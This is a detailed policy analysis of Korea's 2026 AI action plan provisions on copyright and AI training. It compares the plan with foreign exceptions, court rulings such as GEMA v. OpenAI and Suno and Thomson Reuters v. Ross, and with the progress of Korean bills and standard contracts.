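| AI Basic Act or special AI act | Proposal by the second quarter, for companies in general | Bill by the fourth quarter, for AI that benefits the public |
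| Creators' agreement | None reported | "Sufficient agreement" before the Culture Ministry's proposals and the AI bill |
| Standard contracts | Templates for licensing and transferring rights | Templates by the third quarter, plus AI clauses in ordinary contracts by the fourth |

The committee made its largest change to the treatment of works with a market, putting its January assurance in writing. It also told the Culture Ministry to respect the rights of creators who want to be asked for consent before their works are used for training. In the background to item 32, the committee acknowledges that text and data mining exemptions abroad have drawn criticism since generative AI spread. This partly addresses the groups' complaint that the government was citing foreign trends selectively.

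But the committee still called an exception desirable, and it described the exception's purpose in almost the same words as the draft, including the phrase "without legal uncertainty". A ministry official could cite that passage to support a broad exception, or the recommendation to support a narrow law.

The committee uses the phrase "use first, pay later" in a note to the plan's summary, not in item 32. The note applies the principle "only" if there is no market and no marked refusal. Financial News' *Action Plan to Become a Top Three Global AI Power Kicks Off* (2026) reported that the principle would cover works without an explicit refusal, but left out the condition about the market.

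The promise of payment is also weaker in item 32 than in the summary. The committee makes "fair compensation" a basic principle of the Culture Ministry's proposals, but for works without a market it says only that revenue sharing and similar arrangements should be encouraged later. In an endnote, it recommends that attitudes shift toward letting companies use works to increase the total proceeds and then dividing them. It mentions revenue sharing, funds and vouchers as long-term possibilities, without giving a rate or a date.

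Revenue sharing could produce very small payments. If a developer earned 10 billion won a year from a model and shared 1 percent of it equally among the owners of a billion web pages, they would receive a tenth of a won per page. A common fund might be more useful, but most of the money would then go to people chosen by the fund, who might not be the people whose work the developer used.

On disclosure, the committee added that developers would have to keep their training data and explain in outline what it contained. Keeping the data could matter more than the outline, because a court could later order an inspection to find out whether a particular novel was in it. However, the committee lists this duty among the measures for works without a market, although a newspaper would need it just as much. An endnote on protecting creators also suggests checking whether a model can reproduce originals.

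### Agreement and deadlines

The requirement of "sufficient agreement" may be the creators' most valuable gain. The Korean word used, *hapui*, normally means that the parties reach an agreement. The committee generally uses *hyeopui* when it wants one ministry only to consult another, so it probably chose the stronger word deliberately.

The agreement must serve to build "a win-win ecosystem between AI companies and creators", but the committee does not say who has to agree. It could be every major association, most of them, or a few organizations that the ministry invites to a meeting. The sixteen groups would naturally read the requirement as giving them a veto, but if the ministry wants to move quickly, it could read it as a duty to hold more meetings like the one in January.

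The committee also did not say in item 32 whether the Culture Ministry should miss the deadline or act without agreement if the two sides remained divided. The ministry had until the end of June, about four months after the plan's adoption, to finish its proposals and settle a dispute that lawmakers had failed to resolve since 2020.

The final plan gives the Science Ministry until the end of the year for its AI bill and requires the ministry to take account of progress on the Copyright Act. This reduces the risk that a ministry responsible for promoting AI would rewrite copyright on its own. Stephens complains that technology companies in Korea and elsewhere prefer to lobby science and industry ministries for changes to copyright law. Under the plan, these companies would also have to deal with the Culture Ministry, at least for anything beyond AI that benefits the public.

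### Contracts and vouchers

The committee attributes the shortage of deals to existing contracts that leave AI rights unclear. For example, a broadcaster may want to license a drama from 2015 but find that its contract with the scriptwriter covers only broadcasting and repeats. The broadcaster then can't be sure it has the right to sell the script as training data, and a careful developer won't buy it.

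To prevent this in future, the Culture Ministry is to add a clause on AI training to all the standard contracts it issues for fields such as publishing, examination writing and broadcasting. The clause would state whether anyone may distribute the work separately for training, and on what terms.

This measure is useful, but its effect depends heavily on the wording. If the standard clause gives training rights to the broadcaster unless the writer objects, a new writer who needs the job will probably sign it. If it reserves those rights to the writer, the broadcaster has to ask again and offer money. The committee does not say which it prefers. New clauses also don't change contracts that people have already signed, which cover the archives that developers want now.

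The Science Ministry is to produce a plan for the trade in training data by the third quarter. The plan must include vouchers that help small AI companies buy works, and regular channels for talks with copyright holders in each content industry. The vouchers address Park Yeonjeong's point about small companies better than a copyright exception would, at least for works with a seller. Startups get the data, copyright owners get paid, and taxpayers bear part of the cost of a policy meant to benefit the whole country.

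The remaining recommendations are less controversial. The Culture Ministry is to open more state-owned works for AI training once it has cleared the rights, and to settle how copyright applies to content that creators make with AI tools.

### Four works under the two versions

Suppose lawmakers have enacted item 32 as written, and a company in Seoul wants to train a commercial chatbot. Its crawler has found a newspaper article, the lyrics of a song managed by the Korea Music Copyright Association, an anonymous forum post and an illustration on a blog. None carries a notice refusing use for AI training.

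| Work | Under the draft | Under the final plan |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper article | Train now, pay later | Make a deal with the newspaper, or rely on existing fair use |
| Song lyrics | Train now, pay later | Make a deal with the association, or rely on existing fair use |
| Anonymous forum post | Train now, pay later if the writer can be found | Much the same |
| Blog illustration | Train now, pay later | Depends on whether a market exists |

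The newspaper gains the most. It no longer has to refuse in the right form to keep control of its articles, as the draft required, but it has only the rights it had before. The committee says only that the government should encourage deals, not that training on works with a market requires a licence. A developer could still copy the newspaper's articles without asking and argue fair use, as Naver does against the broadcasters.

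The song is similar, with two complications. First, the crawler may have found the lyrics on a fan page unconnected to the association. The company should still need a deal, because the market is for the song and not the page, but it has to recognize the lyrics first. Second, the association needs the culture minister's approval for its rates. If no approved rate covers AI training, the company could be unable to buy a license even after finding the right seller.

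For the forum post, the final plan changes little in practice. The developer may train if its access was lawful, and probably nobody will be paid. In item 32, the committee allows training on works whose owners have not refused "or" whose original owner is unclear. Read literally, this would permit training on an anonymous post even if it carried a do-not-train mark. But the note in the summary allows use first only where there is no such mark, which seems more sensible because a writer can want privacy and still object to training.

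The illustration is the hardest of the four cases. The artist signs her work, so the company knows whom to ask. A Korean collecting society handles literature and art, which suggests a market exists for pictures in general, but she may not belong to it and may never have sold a picture. The company needs a deal with her if lawmakers classify whole fields of work, but if they classify individual works or artists, it can train on the picture because she posted it without refusing such use.

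### What counts as a market

The committee does not name anyone to decide whether a market exists, and its own description could support either answer. It lists news, books, newspapers and broadcast music and video as fields where collecting societies and similar bodies have already created a market, but says in the same item that Korea's market for works used as AI data is still undeveloped.

A developer could therefore argue that "market" means a market for training licences. Very few Korean works have one, so "use first, pay later" would then cover almost everything, including much of the news. The broader reading, which counts ordinary sales and licences, is more plausible, because the committee used news as an example of an established market just after calling the trade in AI training licences undeveloped.

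The broader reading causes a different problem, because many individuals sell their work. An illustrator who licenses a drawing to a café has a market in the ordinary sense, even without a collecting society. If such sales count as a market, the "use first, pay later" proposal would apply mainly to anonymous and amateur material. If a collecting society or something like it is necessary, many working artists would lose the right to be asked first just because their profession is poorly organized. They could form a society to regain that right, but it might take years to sign up members and agree on rates. Stephens suggests using collecting societies to license the work of individual authors and artists, which would give them a strong reason to join one.

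The committee hopes that training on unclaimed works will eventually lead to a market for them. Suppose a developer trains on a set of amateur photographs in 2027 and a photographers' society starts selling licences in 2028. The committee does not say whether the developer would need a licence for its next model or could keep using the dataset it had already built.

The culture minister could settle much of this by publishing a list of fields in which developers must seek a licence. Without such a list, each company would make its own judgment, which a court might reject years later. Companies would then be uncertain about markets instead of fair use, although the committee's main purpose was to give them a clear rule.

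The wording may already have some effect in court. Under the fair use clause, harm to a work's market counts against a developer. The broadcasters suing Naver and OpenAI could cite the presidential committee's view that the market for news is established, while the two companies could cite its remark that the AI data market is undeveloped. Neither statement binds the judges, and actual deals would be better evidence.

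### Models that serve the public

The first two cases in item 32 depend on the kind of work, but the public-interest case depends on who is using the work and why, so it can overlap with the other two. For example, a newspaper article has a market, so an ordinary chatbot company needs a deal or a fair use defence to use it. A company in the Science Ministry's foundation model project might be able to use the same article under the special AI law.

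This could leave creators worse off than "use first, pay later" would. Fair use under Article 35-5 involves no payment, and owners cannot opt out. The committee says the purpose of the existing fair use system should "work properly" for such models, but doesn't mention compensation in that passage. Creators could reply that fair compensation is supposed to be a basic principle, but the committee attaches it to the Culture Ministry's proposals, not the Science Ministry's bill.

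It is also unclear which companies could benefit. The committee mentions models by companies it regards as national champions and, elsewhere in item 32, private models that aim to be open source. It also refers more generally to AI development that spreads the AI ecosystem and increases social benefits, which almost any AI company could claim to do. A large company might train one model on works it had not paid for, release it for free, and use what it learned to improve a commercial product.

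A reasonable case exists for some special treatment of models that taxpayers fund and anyone can use, because the public gets more from the copied works than it would from a private chatbot. This should help the developer under the first fair use factor, the purpose of the use. But it doesn't reduce the harm to a newspaper that loses a licence fee or readers, which the fair use guide counts separately. The Science Ministry and the Culture Ministry announced that guide together, according to Lee, so the Science Ministry could hardly ignore it when drafting the bill.

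The government already supports these models with public money, so it could also include the cost of licensing newspapers, books and broadcasts in the project's budget, an option it lacks for ordinary companies. If the models are as important to the country as the committee believes, the data is a legitimate expense, like the processors and the engineers' salaries.

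## What other countries decided and the foreign rights holders' letter

In their January statement, the sixteen groups said that other countries were making it clear that AI training needs permission, and that the government was relying on exceptional cases in a few countries. This was wrong about the laws then in force. Japan, Singapore and all 27 members of the European Union let companies copy works for commercial data analysis without permission, under various conditions. The groups were closer to the truth about new exceptions, because Australia had rejected one three months earlier and the British government was about to drop the one it had proposed.

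| Place | Commercial AI training in January 2026 | Change since |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Allowed within limits, with no payment or opt-out | Voluntary disclosure code, August 2026 |
| Singapore | Allowed with lawful access, with no payment or opt-out | Consultation opened in August 2026 |
| European Union | Allowed unless the owner has refused | Review of the directive possible from June 2026 |
| Britain | No exception | Exception with opt-out no longer preferred, March 2026 |
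| Australia | No exception, and the government had ruled one out | None known |
| United States | Depends on fair use | First appeals ruling, September 2026 |

### Three exceptions and their limits

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, in force since 2019, lets anyone copy a work as far as necessary if the purpose is not for people to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it. The Korean bill of 2021 used almost the same test. Article 30-4 does not exclude users who benefit commercially, although Stephens writes that it does and Salivio repeats the point.

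Japan's exception has two limits. It does not cover copying done even partly so that people can enjoy the work, and the country's Agency for Cultural Affairs considers training a model to reproduce recognizable parts of an illustrator's pictures to have that purpose. The copying also must not unreasonably harm the copyright owner. The agency's standard example of such harm is copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis.

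Japanese rights holders want the first limit to be read much more broadly. In April 2026, Japan's association of commercial broadcasters (日本民間放送連盟, 2026) told a government panel that developers should not use works without permission for any generative AI whose output people might enjoy. If a court agreed, little of the exception would remain for chatbots and music generators. The broadcasters also complained that developers could train on pirated copies, which are common on large platforms as well as on pirate sites.

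The Japanese government left the exception unchanged. Instead, on 25 August 2026 it adopted a code of principles asking generative AI companies to publish an outline of their training data and methods, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data* (2026). Two further principles concern answering questions from rights holders and users. The code is not binding, but companies that accept it should either follow each principle or explain why they don't. The lawyer 渡邉 (2026), in *生成AI知財プリンシプル・コード*, points out that a company that says it has no system for answering questions must also say when it will have one. BSA (2026), a software industry association, welcomed changes to the draft that narrowed the range of companies covered and made clear that nobody had to reveal trade secrets.

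Five companies filed on 26 October, the first possible day. *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that two of them, Google and the Japanese company ABEJA, said they would not answer questions about individual web addresses. The government does not review the filings. An illustrator who asks whether Google trained on her page will therefore probably not find out, though she needs that information most if she is considering a lawsuit.

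Singapore's exception, in force since November 2021, fits AI training more closely. It covers "computational data analysis", which the statute defines to include using a work as an example to improve a computer program. Companies can rely on it, and a website cannot exclude it by contract. However, the user must have lawful access to the work, so the exception does not cover copies made by bypassing a paywall. The user may also share the copies only for narrow purposes, such as checking results. On 26 August 2026, Singapore opened a consultation that covers access to training material, among other subjects, according to *AI's Black Box Has Entered the Chain of Title* (Brinsa, 2026).

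The European rule is the closest of the three to the committee's December draft because it lets owners opt out, though doing so involves practical difficulties. Owners who don't opt out get no payment, and they cannot opt out of the separate exception for scientific research. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has also required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content.

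European lawmakers agreed on the exceptions in 2019, before chatbots became popular. In July 2025, a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee concluded that large-scale AI training goes far beyond what the exceptions cover, and recommended asking owners for permission before training. The directive provides for a review no earlier than June 2026, in which the European Commission could consider the issue.

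EU member states may agree on little about licensing. They described very different approaches when the Council of the EU asked them about payments for online news. One reported that a collecting society there won authorization to license press publications, including those of non-members, but that country's culture ministry rejected the society's proposed rates. Several publishers withdrew, and the society gave up its authorization. The Korean culture minister also approves collecting societies' rates, so a Korean scheme could fail in the same way.

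### Governments that declined an exception

Australia's attorney general ruled out a text and data mining exception on 26 October 2025 to give creators certainty. That decision was the groups' best example in January. But the Australian government also asked an expert group to consider a paid collective licence under the Copyright Act as well as voluntary deals, so it had not concluded that developers must negotiate with each owner.

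On 18 March 2026, the British government announced that it no longer preferred a copyright exception with an opt-out, the option it had favoured in its consultation. British law still has an exception for non-commercial research. In their letter to the Korean government two months later, foreign rights holders stressed that only 3 percent of the consultation's 11,500 respondents had supported exceptions. This is poor evidence of public opinion, because people chose whether to respond and musicians and writers had campaigned hard, but it does show that the government had persuaded few creators. Ministers also cited gaps in the evidence, doubts about the opt-out and the growth of licensing, which are better reasons for caution than the percentage.

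A House of Lords committee went further, concluding that developers wanted an exception to reduce their risk of losing lawsuits and that calling this a clarification of the law was misleading. That argument is less convincing in Korea. Britain has no general fair use clause, so a company that copies novels there for a commercial model has few defences. Korea has such a clause, Article 35-5, but companies cannot know how a judge will apply it, so their complaint about uncertainty is more believable.

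Stephens and Salivio both correctly list India among the countries without an exception. But in December 2025, a week before the Korean draft appeared, an Indian government committee proposed letting developers train on any work they could lawfully access and pay royalties once their products earned money. This is the closest foreign counterpart to "use first, pay later", and it is harsher on creators because owners could not opt out, as they could under the Korean draft.

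### The Munich rulings on songs inside a model

The German collecting society GEMA has won two cases before the same chamber of the Munich Regional Court. In November 2025 the judges found that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics of nine German songs in a form that users could retrieve. They ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, pay damages and disclose information about its training, according to Particle.news' *Munich Court Rules ChatGPT Violated Copyright Over German Song Lyrics*. The judges rejected OpenAI's arguments that its models store no specific data and that users are responsible for what they request.

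The judges' reasoning depends on distinguishing two kinds of copy. A developer makes the first when it collects and analyzes lyrics, and the European exception can cover that. The judges held that if the finished model can reproduce the lyrics, its parameters contain a second copy, which goes beyond what analysis requires. The ruling is under appeal (Simmons & Simmons, *GEMA v Suno AI*, 2026).

The second case, decided on 31 July 2026, concerned Suno, an American company whose software generates music. Suno's training on six well-known songs, including "Rasputin" and "Forever Young", was undisputed, and the company had ripped the recordings from YouTube, according to CMS's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026). Only the compositions were at issue, and the judges again held the company responsible for the outputs, reports The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights*. The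 judges compared the music themselves in a 143-page judgment, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*.

Suno had trained its models in the United States, so the judges applied American copyright law to that part of the case and rejected fair use. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* calls the decision the first European ruling to find that training entirely outside the EU can lead to liability in Germany. If courts elsewhere followed, foreign developers could not escape liability just by training in a country with more permissive copyright law, and Korean companies that train at home would be at less of a disadvantage. That would weaken the committee's argument about foreign competition.

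GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* presents the judgment as confirming that using its members' works requires a licence, which is broader than the reasoning supports. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* describes the training as infringing if the model reproduces the works in response to relatively simple prompts. A model that learned from "Rasputin" without memorizing it might still come within the exception. American judges also do not have to follow a German court's view of American law.

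In the Munich case, the developer's liability depended largely on whether its model could reproduce original works. The committee suggests a check for this in an endnote, but it probably belongs in the Korean bill itself.

### American judges on fair use

American fair use rulings are more useful to Korean judges because the four factors in Article 35-5 follow the American statute. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that training on books was fair use. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) emphasizes that each judge ruled on the evidence before him.

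In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge considered training a highly transformative use, because the model learned from the books to produce new text. He compared the authors' complaint about competition to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write would create competing books. But he treated Anthropic's permanent library of pirated books as a separate use, and did not excuse it. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. A Korean developer could therefore win the argument over training and still owe a great deal for how it got the works.

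In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta mainly because the authors had brought too little evidence of harm. But he took seriously the argument that a model able to produce large numbers of romance novels might ruin the market for those written by people, even without copying a sentence from them. He expected that authors with better evidence would often win.

Both judges agreed with the developers that lost fees for training licences should not count as harm. The ministry and the Copyright Commission take the opposite view in the Korean fair use guide. So did a judge at the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, who counted harm to a potential market for training data in a 2025 ruling against Ross Intelligence, a legal research company. A Korean court could therefore cite American rulings for either position.

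Ross had trained a search tool with the help of headnotes, short summaries of legal points that editors write for Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. On 29 September 2026 an appeals court in Philadelphia upheld the ruling against Ross, the first decision by an American appeals court on fair use in AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports that the judges called the use "minimally transformative at best" because training was only a step toward a product that competed with Westlaw.

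Rights holders and their critics disagree about how much this matters. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, published *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026). Authors Alliance, an authors' group that supports OpenAI in court, objects in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be put in only a few ways. The judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Ross's tool found passages from court opinions and did not generate text.

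The ruling would help the Korean broadcasters most if they could show that Naver or OpenAI used their news to build a competing news service. It would be less useful to a novelist whose books were used to train a programming assistant.

A more relevant American decision is coming. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that the parties to the combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft asked a New York judge in September 2026 to decide the fair use question without a trial, and that he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders in November. The US Justice Department had filed a 20-page statement on 1 September arguing that copying for training is fair use. Kobayashi (2026), in *AIに記事を学習されても使用料は支払われない？*, notes that the department divided AI development into acquisition, training and output, defended only training, and did not address whether developers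 had acquired the works lawfully. The statement does not bind the judge, but it does not fit well with the groups' account of the international trend.

### The letter of 14 May 2026

Nineteen organizations wrote to the committee's vice chair, Lim Moon-young, and to Representative Kim Dong-ah, who had a separate proposal on AI training. The letter's contact person worked for the Motion Picture Association, which represents the major Hollywood studios. International associations of record companies, music publishers and book publishers also signed, but more than half of the signatories were Korean film and television groups. One was the Directors Guild of Korea, which had not joined the January statement.

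The signatories asked the government not to introduce an exception and to let voluntary licensing develop. They said developers buy licences either to avoid lawsuits or to get good material that isn't freely available online. An exception would remove the first reason for every work it covered, but not the second, since a developer would still have to pay a studio for unreleased footage. The Hollywood studios therefore had less to lose than a small publisher whose whole catalogue is on an open website.

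Recent music deals support the point about lawsuits. Warner Music ended its suits against Suno and its rival Udio by agreeing licences, and Universal did the same with Udio, according to 권 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] '꿈꾸던 어른이 되었나요?'*. The labels might have got much less if the two companies had been certain of winning.

The figures in the letter need more caution. The signatories value the "licensing market" for training data at 2.62 billion dollars in 2024 and expect it to reach 18.5 billion in 2034. Both figures come from a commercial forecast for AI training datasets, a category that normally includes work such as labelling photographs, which may not involve a copyright owner. At the annual growth rate they state, 20.38 percent, the market would also reach only about 16.7 billion by 2034. They value Korea's content industry at 42.9 billion dollars, but most of that comes from selling shows,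 games and music to people, and they do not estimate how much an exception would cost. Their claim that 93.1 percent of foreign visitors planned their trips because of Korean culture comes from a travel company's survey of its own users.

They were selective about foreign law too. They quoted the US Copyright Office's May 2025 warning that training could seriously harm the market for works, but not its statement in the same report that some training may be fair use. They also warned of "unrestricted" training, although the committee had by then limited its proposal to works that had no market and whose owners were unclear or had not refused.

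They had better support for their claim that no country had produced evidence that a text and data mining exception leads to successful AI companies. The leading developers are American and Chinese, and neither country has such an exception, while Japan has had one in some form since 2010. But American developers have relied on fair use, so their success doesn't show that they would have done as well under a strict permission rule.

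Finally, the signatories asked the government to wait for "at least two significant court cases", presumably the broadcasters' suits against Naver and OpenAI. Waiting until the Naver ruling in February 2027 would do little harm. But the judges may decide that case on the contract alone, and the OpenAI suit could take years. Delay also helps copyright owners, because uncertainty gives cautious companies a reason to buy licences. The signatories also called fair use adequate to facilitate AI development. This concession, which the sixteen groups had avoided, implies that some training needs no permission.

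### The three-step test and payment after use

The signatories also argued that a commercial exception without effective protections for owners would very likely break Korea's treaty obligations. Those obligations include the three-step test, which appears in the Berne Convention, the World Trade Organization's TRIPS Agreement and two later copyright treaties. An exception must cover only special cases, must not conflict with normal exploitation of the work and must not unreasonably harm the owner. One that fails any step breaches the treaty. In 2000 a WTO panel applied the test to an American law that let many bars, restaurants and shops play broadcast music without paying. The panel said a special case must be clearly defined and narrow in reach. A use conflicts with normal exploitation if it competes with the ways owners usually earn money from a work, or are likely to in future. The third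 step forbids an unreasonable loss of income. The main exemption failed because it covered most American bars and restaurants and nearly half of the shops.

Payment matters only at the third step. The countries that adopted the test in 1967 illustrated this with photocopying. A law cannot allow copying so extensive that it conflicts with normal exploitation of the work, but it can allow less extensive copying that is still substantial, for example in industry, as long as the user pays fairly.

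The case for "use first, pay later" was therefore weakest for works such as newspaper articles. Newspapers have begun to sell training licences, so a developer that trains without asking undercuts that income, and later compensation does not fix the problem. The committee could have answered that a newspaper was free to opt out and sell licences as before. That answer is reasonable for a large newspaper with a web team, but not for an illustrator who can't control how websites show her pictures. Some critics add that requiring an opt-out is a formality, and the Berne Convention forbids making foreign authors' rights depend on formalities.

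An anonymous forum post has no normal exploitation to conflict with, so it easily passes the second step, and a small payment, or perhaps none, would satisfy the third. The committee removed much of the problem at the second step by excluding works with a market from the final plan. But it also weakened the promise of payment, which makes the third step harder to satisfy for creators in between, such as an illustrator who occasionally sells a picture but belongs to no collecting society. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring payment to any creator who comes forward.

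Even a clear breach might have few consequences. Only another government can bring a WTO complaint, and none is known to have challenged the Japanese or Singaporean exceptions, which require no payment. The United States would be the obvious government to complain on Hollywood's behalf, but its Justice Department is arguing in an American court that training is fair use. After losing the WTO case over its copyright exemption for bars and restaurants, the United States paid compensation for three years and kept the exemption.

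### Which side the trend favours

Since late 2025, governments considering a new exception have moved modestly toward the groups' position. Australia and Britain considered one and backed away, and Japan responded to creators' complaints with a weak code on disclosure. But Japan, Singapore and the EU have kept their existing exceptions, and no court in the main cases has held that all AI training needs permission. The groups were therefore wrong to present their position as the international norm.

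The committee has little foreign precedent for letting developers use works first and pay later. The exceptions in Japan, Singapore and the EU don't require developers to pay copyright owners, so on payment the committee's draft was more generous to creators than the laws it could cite. India's proposal is the main example of payment after use, and no country discussed here has yet shown that such a scheme can get money to the people whose work was used.

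## What became of the copyright measures by December 2026

By early December 2026, Korea had not tried payment after use for AI training either. No known bill would change the Copyright Act as the committee recommended. The ministries made more progress on measures that didn't need a vote in the National Assembly.

| Measure in item 32 | Deadline (end of month) | Position in early December 2026 |
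|---|---|---|
| Copyright Act | Proposals in June, bill in September | Ministry still studying reform, no known bill |
| AI Basic Act or special AI act | December | No known bill of the kind the committee described |
| Standard contracts for AI training | September | Two drafts published, final versions planned for December |
| AI clauses in ordinary contracts | December | No known result |
| Status of works made with AI tools | June | New registration rules and guide planned for the end of the year or early 2027 |
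| Government-owned works | March | Two new licences announced on 28 January |
| Plan for trade in training data | September | Some parts announced, no known complete plan |

### The Copyright Act

Park Hyeon-seong, who heads the Culture Ministry's copyright policy division, presented its plans for AI at a forum in Seoul on 12 November. He announced new rules for registering copyright and a database of rights information, according to ZDNet Korea's *저작권 등록 때 AI 활용 밝히도록…정부, 제도 개선 추진* (2026). The ministry had spent the year researching legal reform and considering how to respond to disputes over AI training and outputs. It was apparently still doing work that the committee had wanted finished by June.

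The Copyright Commission chose other subjects for a 20 November seminar on reforming the Act. ZDNet Korea lists two main topics, the right of public transmission and a proposed right against digital replicas, which would protect actors and singers whose performances are imitated with AI. The proposed right would not settle whether developers may train AI on recordings.

The committee's condition of "sufficient agreement" may explain some of the delay, since AI companies and creators had shown little sign of agreeing. If the ministry treated agreement as a requirement, it was right to miss the deadline. The ministry may also have wanted to wait for the Naver ruling, due in February 2027.

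The main official guidance on AI training is still the February 2026 fair use guide, which doesn't bind any court. 권, a patent attorney, criticized the government for this in December, arguing that discussion abroad had already moved on to training and compensation.

### Bills on AI

The Science Ministry's bill on AI that benefits the public is due by the end of December. Members of the Assembly proposed nine amendments of their own to the AI Basic Act between 22 June and 3 August, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. Most of the amendments 안 describes deal with subjects other than copyright, such as the security of AI agents, labels on AI-generated content and the use of AI to manage workers.

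One of the nine could affect copyright. On 26 June, Lee Hun-gi and other members proposed amending the Act to establish the principle that developers may use training data that isn't personal information. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending AI Basic Act* (2026) lists the bill as under deliberation. A novel is not personal information, so a developer might argue that the principle covers it. If that were right, the bill would create a broader exception than the committee's December draft, apparently without payment or an opt-out.

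But the sponsors' stated aim of filling a gap left by the Personal Information Protection Act suggests a narrower meaning. Factory sensor readings, for example, are not personal information and often have no copyright owner, yet a company may be unsure whether it can use them. A court would probably hesitate to read a general principle about data as overriding a novelist's specific right to control copying. Adding a sentence stating that the Copyright Act is unaffected would remove the doubt.

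Part of the foreign rights holders' letter in May responded to Representative Kim Dong-ah's separate proposal on AI training. Little about the proposal has appeared publicly since, and there is no sign that it has become law.

In September 2025, the Ministry of SMEs and Startups was preparing a separate bill to help small businesses use AI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease Data Regulations Hindering AI Training*. The bill would include a text and data mining exemption. The ministry expected to propose it that month, three months before the committee published its draft. No such exemption is known to have become law.

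An exemption limited to small companies would address the industry's complaint about the cost of licensing for startups. But a songwriter would lose the same licence fee regardless of the size of the company that copied her song. Lawmakers would also have to decide what happens when a small company grows, or when a large one buys it for its dataset.

### The amendment on piracy

The Assembly amended the Copyright Act in 2026, but it did so to fight piracy. Members introduced the bill on 10 December 2025, five days before the committee published its draft plan. The Assembly passed it on 29 January, according to Shin & Kim's *저작권법, 공연법 및 국민체육진흥법 개정안의 주요 내용 및 시사점* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Amendment to Copyright Act including copyright protection regulation was adopted* (2026) gives the adoption date as 10 February, which is probably when the government promulgated the amendment.

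The culture minister can now order internet companies to block pirated material immediately in urgent cases. Knowingly running a for-profit website that links to pirated copies is now an infringement in itself. Courts could previously treat it only as helping someone else to infringe. The blocking rules took effect in May and most of the other changes on 11 August.

The amendment contains no exception for AI training and no duty to license, but its penalties could still affect AI companies. A court may now award up to five times the loss it recognizes for deliberate infringement. The maximum criminal penalty for copyright infringement rises from five years in prison or a fine of 50 million won to seven years or 100 million won.

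If a developer knowingly took books from a pirate site and a court found that the copying cost the publisher 100 million won, the developer might have to pay 500 million. A company that copied lawfully accessible pages and believed this was fair use has a better argument that it did not infringe deliberately. The change probably makes little difference to the broadcasters' claims against Naver, which concern training before August.

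Lawmakers passed the piracy bill in seven weeks but have been discussing an exception for data analysis since 2020. The piracy bill moved faster because broadcasters, publishers and most technology companies can all support action against pirate sites. For AI developers, the Assembly has made the consequences of misjudging the law more serious, while the ministry has not yet made the law easier to predict.

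### The standard contracts

The Culture Ministry missed the September deadline for its standard contracts but had drafts ready by late November. People in the market considered its four existing general contracts for licensing and transferring copyright inadequate for AI training. In May the ministry began work on new ones with the law firm Shin & Kim, and it consulted rights holders, AI developers and data traders, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI 학습용 저작물 이용 기준 마련…문체부, 표준계약서 공청회 개최* (2026).

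The ministry published two draft standard contracts on Monday 23 November, one for licensing works for AI training and one for transferring their copyright. It accepted written questions until Wednesday evening and scheduled a 90-minute public hearing for Thursday. The committee had allowed 20 days for comments on its plan. The short notice matters less here because nobody has to use a standard contract, but a small writers' association could hardly have collected its members' views in three days. The ministry planned to issue the final versions by the end of the year.

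A licence for AI training raises questions that a contract to print a novel does not. Suppose a publisher licenses a thousand novels to a chatbot company for three years. The two sides need to agree on at least five points:

1. **Scope.** The company might want to train a model, test it, or let the chatbot look up and quote passages for users. The last of these competes most directly with the books, so the publisher should charge more for it or leave it out.
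2. **Retraining.** Developers usually reuse a dataset for their next model. If the licence covers "the model" without saying which version, the publisher may find that it has sold several generations for the price of one.
3. **Deletion.** When the three years end, the company can delete its copies of the novels, but it cannot easily remove what the model learned from them. The contract should say whether the company may go on selling the old model.
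4. **Payment.** A single fee is simple and gives the publisher certain income. A share of revenue pays more if the chatbot succeeds, but the publisher has to trust the company's accounts and agree on how much of the revenue the novels earned.
5. **Disclosure.** The publisher can't enforce any of these limits without records of which models used the novels. The company will want to keep other details of its training secret, so an independent auditor may be a sensible compromise.

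A template can alert publishers to these questions, but it helps much less with bargaining power. A small publisher may know to ask for a limit on retraining and still accept an unlimited licence because the company can buy similar novels elsewhere.

The transfer contract is riskier for creators. A novelist who licenses her book to one developer can usually license it to another later. If she transfers the copyright, the buyer can collect those later fees and decide who else may train on the book. A transfer may suit someone paid to write examination questions or sample conversations for an AI company, but few novelists should accept one unless the price is much higher.

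### A register and insurance for developers

The Culture Ministry also plans to open a database by the end of 2026 that shows who owns a work, on what terms it is available and whether the owner allows its use in AI training. Developers currently have to gather this information from individual authors, publishers and collecting societies. The ministry intends to standardize the information and later let developers apply for licences through the same system.

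This is close to the central register that would make it easier for creators to refuse. But the plans don't appear to require developers to check the database, so a company could still train on whatever its crawler finds. Even so, a recorded refusal might help a novelist in court, because the company would find it harder to say it couldn't have known her wishes.

The ministry will begin the database with literature and music. This is reasonable because collecting societies already hold much of the information, but an illustrator who belongs to no society will have to wait. At the November forum, the American lawyer Steven Tepp, a former counsel at the US Copyright Office, pointed out that large publishers already sign deals with AI companies, while individual writers, photographers and composers struggle to get paid. The database will help with this only if people outside the societies can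 add their own works.

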